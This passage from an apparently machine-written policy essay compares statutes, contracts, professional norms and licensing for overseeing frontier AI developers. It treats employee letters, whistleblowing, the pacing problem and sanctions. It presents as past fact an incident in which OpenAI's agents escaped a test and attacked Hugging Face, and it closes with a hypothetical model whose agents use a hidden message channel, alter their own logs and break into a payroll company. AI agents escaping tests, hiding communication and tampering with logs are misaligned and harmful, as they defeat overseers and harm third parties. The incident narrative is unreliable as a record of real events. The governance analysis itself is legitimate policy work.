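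More than 1,100 people from nearly a dozen companies signed on the first day, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The total had reached 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces an informal count from the first evening that found 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its DeepMind unit. These were 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of the companies' LinkedIn headcounts, which include people who don't build models, so the share among researchers was probably higher. Elon Musk's xAI was the only lab conspicuously absent.

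Anthropic supported the letter. OpenAI said the world might one day need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the U.S. government. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. None of these replies changed what the companies were doing that week.

The letter also committed its signers to much less than the 1974 moratorium had. Berg's committee gave up experiments its own members might have done, whereas an engineer who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could still start a training run without breaking her word. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that AI could cause human extinction, accused the signers of "softpedaling" the danger. Thezvi thinks the mild wording is why so many people signed. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,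 OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that the signers he knew wanted only the ability to pause later, not a pause now.

Employees can learn from even a mild letter how many of their colleagues share a worry. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing, and added that companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. In an earlier letter about military uses of AI, Google and OpenAI employees similarly wrote that pressure on each company works only if "none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

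It is hard to tell whether the letter affected the companies' plans. That summer, Sam Altman said OpenAI might have to pace its development, but he was reacting to the Hugging Face attack, which he called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Amodei proposed a slowdown seven weeks after the letter, but he had signed it himself.

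Employees have more power when they threaten to stop working. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, though it dropped that promise in 2025. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. The board that fired him ran the nonprofit that was supposed to oversee the company, so employees do not always use this power to strengthen oversight.

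AI researchers and engineers have this power because their skills are scarce. If AI models do more of the work of building their successors, a company will need fewer people who could refuse to do it.

### Resignations and agreements to keep quiet

A single employee can also resign publicly. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. Outsiders learn from a resignation like his that something may be wrong, but the person who leaves can no longer see what the company does. If the most cautious people leave first, those who remain are also less likely to object.

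That same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or reveal the promise. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said this equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the terms. OpenAI then told former employees they could keep their equity and released most of them from the promise.

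A company can silence people with such terms without ever enforcing them. Suppose a former engineer has $2 million in equity and thinks that criticizing her old employer carries a 10% risk of losing it. Speaking up then has an expected cost to her of $200,000, which her colleagues won't cover even if they admire her for it, while almost all of the benefit goes to other people.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements that kept them from raising concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). A developer has good reasons to keep model weights and training methods secret, but an agreement that also covers failed safety tests can prevent the reports that a professional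 norm would require.

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried these employees was legal. SB 53 now protects some reports of catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law. It may also strengthen an engineer's right to refuse. California's Labor Code forbids employers to punish someone for refusing to take part in violating a state statute, and a developer that breaks its published safety framework now violates SB 53. If Developer A's framework requires monitoring, an engineer told to run a test without it could probably refuse and keep her job.

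### Should AI engineers need a license?

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, has proposed turning AI engineering into a profession like medicine, with licenses and malpractice suits. A state could start more narrowly by requiring a licensed engineer to sign a statement before each frontier release that the company had run the tests it described and reported all the results.

At present, if an engineer at an AI company refuses to approve a misleading report, her manager can ask someone else to approve it. If signing a false report could end the signer's career, every replacement would have the same reason to refuse, and the manager would know this before asking.

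Around 2000, the ACM opposed licensing software engineers as premature. The same objection is stronger for AI. An exam can test whether an engineer knows how much load a steel rod will bear, but researchers have no agreed method for showing that a model will behave safely after release. A license to certify models as safe would therefore give the public false confidence. The objection is much weaker for a signature that covers only facts, such as which tests the company ran and whether monitoring was on.

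Voluntary licenses have attracted little interest. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and decided to drop it when fewer than 100 people had taken it. Most American engineers have no license, partly because many states exempt those who design products for a manufacturer. A license for AI engineers would probably matter only if a law required it for something specific, like signing off on a release.

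Large teams also make it difficult for one engineer to sign for an entire frontier model, because hundreds of people may contribute to it and no single person can check the training data, the code and the safeguards. After the Hyatt walkway collapse, the court held one engineer responsible for other people's work, but he could have checked the walkway supports with a fairly simple calculation. An engineer who signed for an entire model would have to trust her colleagues, and the developer might pick a junior employee to take the blame. A few senior people could instead sign for the parts they actually supervise, such as testing and security.

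Licensing also keeps people out of a profession. Frontier developers hire physicists, mathematicians and self-taught programmers from many countries, and requiring a degree could exclude some of the best. Established members of a profession may welcome the reduced competition. When engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court in 1978, they said it protected the public. In 2015, the Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. Most of the board's members were practicing dentists, and it could not claim the state's immunity from antitrust law because the state did not actively supervise it. A licensing board run by employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would also need active state supervision to claim that immunity.

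Most of these drawbacks would be small if only a few people at each large developer needed a license. Students, startups and most researchers could work as they do now. This narrow license seems worth trying, but a general license for AI engineers would exclude many people before anyone knew what to test them on.

### What insiders can do that outsiders cannot

Employees are especially useful for obtaining and verifying information. An evaluator sees the records a developer provides, but an engineer may know that some are missing. She can also recognize a test that her team designed to be easy but that might impress an outsider.

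A developer that wants to hide something therefore has to worry about how many employees know. Suppose 50 people at A know that it concealed a failed test, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to about 92%. But A could tell fewer people. If only five know, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of a report is about 10%.

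Real employees influence one another, so the true chances could be higher or lower. Fifty people may each assume that someone else will speak up. One person who reports a danger and keeps her job may encourage several more.

Employees can also act sooner than anyone outside the company. If agents start to escape from a test, the engineer on duty can shut the test down long before a regulator hears of it. Construction companies often let any worker stop a job that looks dangerous, and an AI developer could give its engineers the same authority over training runs and tests. The developer would have to accept some false alarms, because engineers who expect to be punished for a needless shutdown will wait until they are sure of the danger.

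## Dividing the work when the technology changes faster than the rules

Every form of oversight is good at some tasks and poor at others. An engineer, for example, can halt a dangerous test within minutes, but she cannot fine her employer or make a rival company halt its tests. The table gives one case for each combination of task and form of oversight.

| Task | Statute | Contract | Norm or pledge |
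|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Partly worked: SB 53 holds developers to their own frameworks but sets no minimum | Failed: Microsoft and OpenAI's later test for AGI measured profit, not danger | Worked: biologists in 1974 named the experiments they would defer |
| Obtaining information | Partly worked: the European Commission questioned many developers at once, but SB 53 may not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack | Partly worked: Frontier Model Forum members may warn each other but don't have to | Partly worked: Jan Leike's resignation suggested a problem at OpenAI but gave few details |
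| Verifying it | Worked: Gujarat's regulator took the choice of auditor away from factories | Partly worked: METR and Redwood Research found faults at OpenAI but could publish only a summary | Failed: the White House commitments of 2023 included no checks |
| Deciding whether work may go on | Untested: the Commission can ask for a model's withdrawal but does not appear to have done so | Failed: the published terms give OpenAI's evaluators no power to stop a training run | Failed: Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause |
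| Sanctioning breaches | Undecided: California sued OpenAI under older laws | Worked: the NIH withheld grants from biologists who broke its conditions | Failed: for years, the chemical industry's Responsible Care program expelled nobody |

All three clear successes come from outside AI, where conditions were easier. The biologists gave up only a few kinds of experiment for seven months, Gujarat's regulator already had power over the factories, and the NIH controlled the funding. The AI statutes are too new to judge. By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the Commission had had the power to fine developers for only four months.

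Contracts have produced the best verification of an AI developer so far. According to CNA, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not checked OpenAI's repairs. No outsider stopped a training run in any of the AI cases.

### The pacing argument

Many people who favor private oversight of AI start from the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

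1. AI changes faster than legislatures act.
2. Detailed rules in a statute therefore go out of date.
3. So legislatures should leave the detail to private bodies.

Testing the first premise requires a measure of how fast AI changes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and found the task length at which each AI model succeeded half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though the doubling time for the newest models appeared closer to four months. The table below uses seven months for the EU's AI Act, because most of its history came before the speed-up, and four months for everything else.

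| Instrument | Start | In effect | Time taken | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months | About 160 times |
| SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 8 times |
| White House accord | Signing, September 2026 | Deadline for minimum internal standards, January 2027 | 4 months | 2 times |
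| OpenAI's evaluator agreements | Altman's promise, September 2026 | November 2026 | 2 months | 1.4 times |

The technology does change faster than the rules, but the size of the gap varies widely. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had no duties for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. California moved much faster. Lawmakers added SB 53's main rules for frontier developers in July 2025, and the rules took effect about six months later. But the state had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047, and the process took nearly two years if counted from that bill's introduction.

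The accord and the evaluator agreements were reached quickly partly because they settled little. By the end of December, the accord's signatories have to announce only a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls in areas like cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes the White House. The evaluator agreements last only weeks or months, while SB 53 has no end date.

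Growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete is also a poor measure of how outdated a law has become. A reporting duty, for example, does not become one eighth as useful when models can complete tasks eight times as long.

### Which rules go out of date

Technical limits go out of date fastest. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continues, a model that needed SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations when the law took effect would need only 3.5 × 10^25 a year later. A developer could then train an equally capable model that the law doesn't cover.

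Duties to report incidents and to let outsiders test models contain no such number, but their details can still become outdated. Fifteen days may have seemed a short reporting deadline in 2025, but the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face lasted only two and a half days. A law that names a particular test will also fail once models can recognize that test or pass it easily.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow from the start, rather than outdated by new technology. In 2025, the legislature could have covered serious near misses, which other industries already reported. The definition may have missed the attack only seven months after the law took effect. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

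States can act against AI developers under general laws, some of them very old, that don't mention AI. California is using a nuisance provision from 1872 against OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 over ChatGPT combines its consumer protection law with claims of negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The drawback of such general laws is delay. Blycha, Myint and colleagues object in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that courts answer legal questions about AI agents slowly and after the event, if they answer them at all.

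So the second premise is true of thresholds and named tests, partly true of deadlines and definitions, and mostly false of general duties.

### Why the detail need not go to private bodies

A legislature can leave detail that may go out of date to a public agency, rather than to contracts or professional norms. The European Commission can change the EU's computing threshold without a new law. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a framework for managing AI risk in 2023 and added a supplement on generative AI a year later. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites the framework as a precedent for an incident-reporting form that a public coordinator would revise at least once a year, and sooner in an emergency.

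Private bodies can loosen their rules as quickly as they can tighten them. Anthropic needed no one's permission to drop its pause promise, and OpenAI and Microsoft ended most of the AGI clause by amending their contract. Anyone who objects to a voluntary rule can also decline to adopt it. In November 2026, six countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promised some independent testing, early warnings and the shutdown of systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises.

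Besides moving faster, private bodies can try several methods at once, and a bad test by one evaluator does less damage than a bad test that the law requires of everyone. This is a good reason to let them design tests, but it gives them no special claim to decide how much risk the public should bear.

### Deciding before anyone knows enough

David Collingridge described a wider version of the pacing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can change its course easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Faster legislation would not solve this, because legislators who acted early would not yet know what harm they needed to prevent.

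Frontier AI has already become expensive to redirect. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A rule that left much of that capacity idle would meet far more resistance than the same rule would have in 2021.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Under his approach, an open-weight release, which nobody can undo, would need stronger evidence of safety than a model that stays on its developer's servers. The same reasoning applies to regulators, who can drop a temporary testing duty more easily than they can break up a company.

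### Precise rules or general standards

A legislature can write a precise rule, such as "report within 72 hours", or a general standard, such as "test adequately". Louis Kaplow, in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), compared their costs. A rule costs more to write, because somebody has to work out its content in advance. A standard costs more each time someone applies it, because companies must guess what it requires and judges must work out its content later. If the rule costs an extra F to write and saves s each time someone applies it, it is worth writing if

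n × s > F

where n is the number of times people will apply it before it goes out of date.

Suppose a precise testing rule costs an extra $3 million in expert time and saves a developer $200,000 in legal advice per release. The rule pays for itself after 15 releases. Five developers that each release four models a year would reach that number in nine months. If new models make the test useless after six months, the rule covers only ten releases and saves $2 million, which is $1 million less than its extra cost.

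Frontier AI has few developers and changes fast, so a detailed testing rule would apply to few cases before it became outdated. That favors general standards for the content of tests. Reporting deadlines should be precise, because a precise deadline takes almost no extra work to write and stays useful longer. The EU roughly follows this division. Its AI Act calls for "state of the art" testing, and its code of practice sets deadlines in days.

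### Duties to plan and document

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), distinguished rules by the stage at which they intervene. The government can tell a company what equipment to use or what result to achieve, or it can require the company to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them. Under the third approach, food companies must identify the points in production where contamination could occur and monitor them. Coglianese and Lazer thought planning requirements work best where companies differ a lot and the government can't easily measure results. Frontier AI fits both conditions, and SB 53 imposes a planning requirement by making developers write safety frameworks.

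There is some evidence that planning duties change behavior. Lori Bennear, in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), compared factories in American states that required plans for reducing toxic chemicals with factories in states that did not. The requirement cut reported releases by roughly 30%, but the effect faded after about six years. Many of those factories probably found inexpensive ways to reduce releases once they had to look for them. An AI developer may also find inexpensive improvements, such as switching on a monitor that had been left off, but a planning duty is a weaker tool when safety requires the developer to give up revenue.

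A planning duty also fails if checking falls too far behind building. Suppose Developer A finishes a model every four months and one independent team needs six months to review each. The team finishes reviewing the first model six months after A completes it, but the delay grows to eight months for the second and ten for the third. By the time the third review ends, A has built two newer models. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this "review debt". They want developers to publish how long building and reviewing take, and to state in advance which checks they must complete before taking the next step.

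A developer could easily manipulate such figures by starting to time the build late or defining the review narrowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an outside supervisor to eventually time both. They also admit that a long review can be a bad one. Still, a regulator could treat a growing delay as a warning without having to understand the models.

### Expiry dates and automatic triggers

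If a statute expires on a fixed date, its supporters have to show that it still makes sense, and opponents may accept a strict rule more readily because it is temporary. But a useful law may lapse because legislators are busy or quarreling. The 2015 law that lets American companies exchange cyber threat information without antitrust liability expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress took about six weeks to restore it. An expiry date therefore suits a technical threshold or an antitrust exemption better than a basic duty to report incidents.

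A rule can also adjust itself. Under the Basel standards for banks, a bank with riskier assets must hold more capital. Mehta would apply the same idea to models that developers use internally. A model's score is

C × A × R

where C is its effective training compute, A is its autonomy compared with the most autonomous system in the industry, and R is its reach compared with the most widely deployed one. A and R run from 0 to 1. A higher score would bring stricter isolation, more audits or slower deployment, without a vote in any legislature.

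A model with C = 2 × 10^26, A = 0.8 and R = 0.05 scores 8 × 10^24. If its developer connects it to many more systems and R rises to 0.5, the score rises tenfold and the safeguards tighten. Mehta adds a minimum value of R for very capable models, because a model in a sealed test environment would otherwise score almost zero and look safe. The attack on Hugging Face shows why the minimum matters, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no reach at all.

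Mehta calls the score an estimate, and developers would have an incentive to report low values. No American agency currently has the power to require such reports, so he proposes starting with a voluntary pilot.

### Sanctions that grow

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with persuasion and move to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a license if a company keeps resisting. Starting with the harshest penalty antagonizes companies that would have cooperated, while relying on persuasion alone gives the worst companies nothing to fear. Most cases end with persuasion or a warning, but only because companies believe the regulator will impose harsher penalties if necessary.

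The Commission can take most of these steps, from requesting information to imposing fines and ordering withdrawal. SB 53's strongest penalty is a fine of up to $1 million, so a company that can afford it has little reason to respond to a warning.

A regulator must also be willing to use its powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Credit Suisse, a bank that Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about for years. The regulator used many of its powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An AI regulator could face a harder choice, because halting a leading developer might make the country fall behind in the AI race. Practicing smaller interventions, such as a two-day halt to a single test, would make the threat of halting a developer more believable.

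### Whether enforcement supports or replaces cooperation

Dividing oversight among several instruments would be a mistake if they undermined each other. For *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (2002), Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger surveyed managers whose companies bought information services from outside suppliers. Managers who reported more detailed contracts also reported more trust and openness, and managers were most satisfied when they had both. A contract can limit what each side gains by cheating and specify how to handle surprises, which makes informal cooperation safer. But the survey can't rule out that companies on good terms find it easier to write detailed contracts.

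A well-known experiment suggests the opposite. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers removed the fine. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but were willing to pay to be late once there was a price.

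A $1 million fine might have a similar effect on a frontier developer. Before SB 53, a manager who wanted to ignore the company's safety framework had to justify breaking a promise. Now she could treat the fine as a minor business expense. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and a lawsuit by the state would cost the company much more than the fine. The Haifa study also tested a tiny penalty on parents, so it is a better argument against small fines than against fines in general.

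A weaker promise can also displace a stronger one. Thezvi points out that when OpenAI linked its evaluator agreements to the White House accord, it did not mention Altman's earlier promise. The accord gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet. OpenAI might have backed away from that promise anyway, but a government that collects pledges should avoid asking for less than companies have already offered.

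Formal terms seem most likely to support cooperation when they supply information or a procedure. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly, so it can tell other researchers if OpenAI withholds something important. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists cooling-off periods among its protocols. California's legislature weakened this kind of safeguard in its law on AI auditors.

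### Three ways to divide the work

One option is to put statutes first. A legislature sets the duties, and a public agency inspects developers and decides whether dangerous work may continue. Statutes cover even developers that would never sign an agreement. The best objection is that the agency may not know enough to use its powers well. An agency that can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one will either approve nearly everything or block models for the wrong reasons, and its mistakes will affect the whole industry. Better pay and more staff would help, but developers can outbid any government for researchers. The objection is weaker against reporting duties and emergency halts, since it takes less expertise to recognize that AI agents have broken into another company than to predict that they will.

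A legislature could instead set the goals and license private bodies to do the inspecting, with an agency overseeing them. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, objects in his Dispatch article *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that governments would lose touch with the technology. Officials who rarely examine models themselves will eventually be unable to tell a good private inspector from a bad one, yet only the government can step in when something goes badly wrong.

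Writing about the early version of California's SB 813, Leicht notices a strange incentive in its protection from lawsuits. Developers will join only if the courts seem unpredictable enough to frighten careful companies, so making liability law fairer would weaken the scheme. He also doubts that lawsuits frighten developers who believe their next model will transform the world. Neither point applies to a law that makes private inspection compulsory, but his worry about state capacity does. He would accept private oversight only if the government builds its own expertise at the same time.

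The last option is to put private law first and rely on contracts, insurance and lawsuits, with new statutes only where these fail. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar starting point. Developers would first publish who can stop a training run, then sign contracts that give an outsider that power, but legislatures would later make the arrangement permanent. They examined fifty older safeguards, from football referees to the checks before a rocket launch, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because safeguards that began this way and died out are less likely to be on such a list.

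Their banking example also shows the best objection to private law, which is that it does not bind outsiders. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that examined its members and could expel them. In the panic of 1907, some of the worst runs hit trust companies, most of which did not belong to the clearing house. Congress created the Federal Reserve six years later. A contract between frontier developers would similarly leave out any company that refused to sign, and that company might be the most dangerous.

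### One training run under each division

Suppose Developer A starts training a model on February 1. On May 10, an engineer notices that agents running on an early version are exchanging messages through a channel nobody set up. On June 20, several hundred of these agents escape from a test and break into a payroll company, which loses $30 million.

In January, A is still planning the run. If statutes come first, A must send its plan to the agency, whose staff compare it with a checklist. A licensed inspector that has worked on similar models would probably ask better questions, such as whether the test environment shares any servers with the rest of the company. Under private law, an insurer might ask the same questions, but only if A buys insurance, and A can choose the insurer that asks the fewest.

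By March, the model has learned to alter its own activity logs, which nobody had planned for. The agency's required tests don't cover this, and revising them takes three months of public consultation. The licensed inspector adds a test within two weeks because its license requires it to meet a goal rather than follow a fixed list of tests. An evaluator under contract also notices the problem, but its agreement covers only four claims about the model, and Developer A has to consent before it can examine anything else.

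The strange messages in May offer the best chance to prevent the attack. If the statute covers serious near misses, A has to tell the agency within 72 hours. A licensed inspector with access to the monitoring system might see the messages without waiting for A. It could not stop the run, but it could ask the agency to order a stop. The evaluator under contract can warn A's managers and mention the problem in a public report in September. The insurer may hear nothing until A renews its policy.

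Whether any of this prevents the attack depends on how quickly somebody understands the messages. At OpenAI, engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. If the agency or the licensed inspector also took two months, it would understand the messages on July 10, almost three weeks after the break-in, and would have done no better than the contract. A rule that pauses the test until someone explains the messages would avoid the problem, though it would also cause some false alarms.

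After the attack, the agency can order A to stop the same day and warn other developers. With licensed inspectors, the order may take a day or two longer because the agency has to check someone else's report. Under private law, the company that rents computers to A could cut off access within the hour if its contract allows this, but it might hesitate to lose its biggest customer. Under all three divisions, the payroll company can sue A for its $30 million but may wait years for the money.

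Meanwhile, Developer C is training a similar model and has signed no agreement. Private law gives nobody the right to inspect C, and anyone C harms in the future has no claim yet. An agency could order C the next day to run the same check on its agents, if C trains its model in a country where the agency has jurisdiction.
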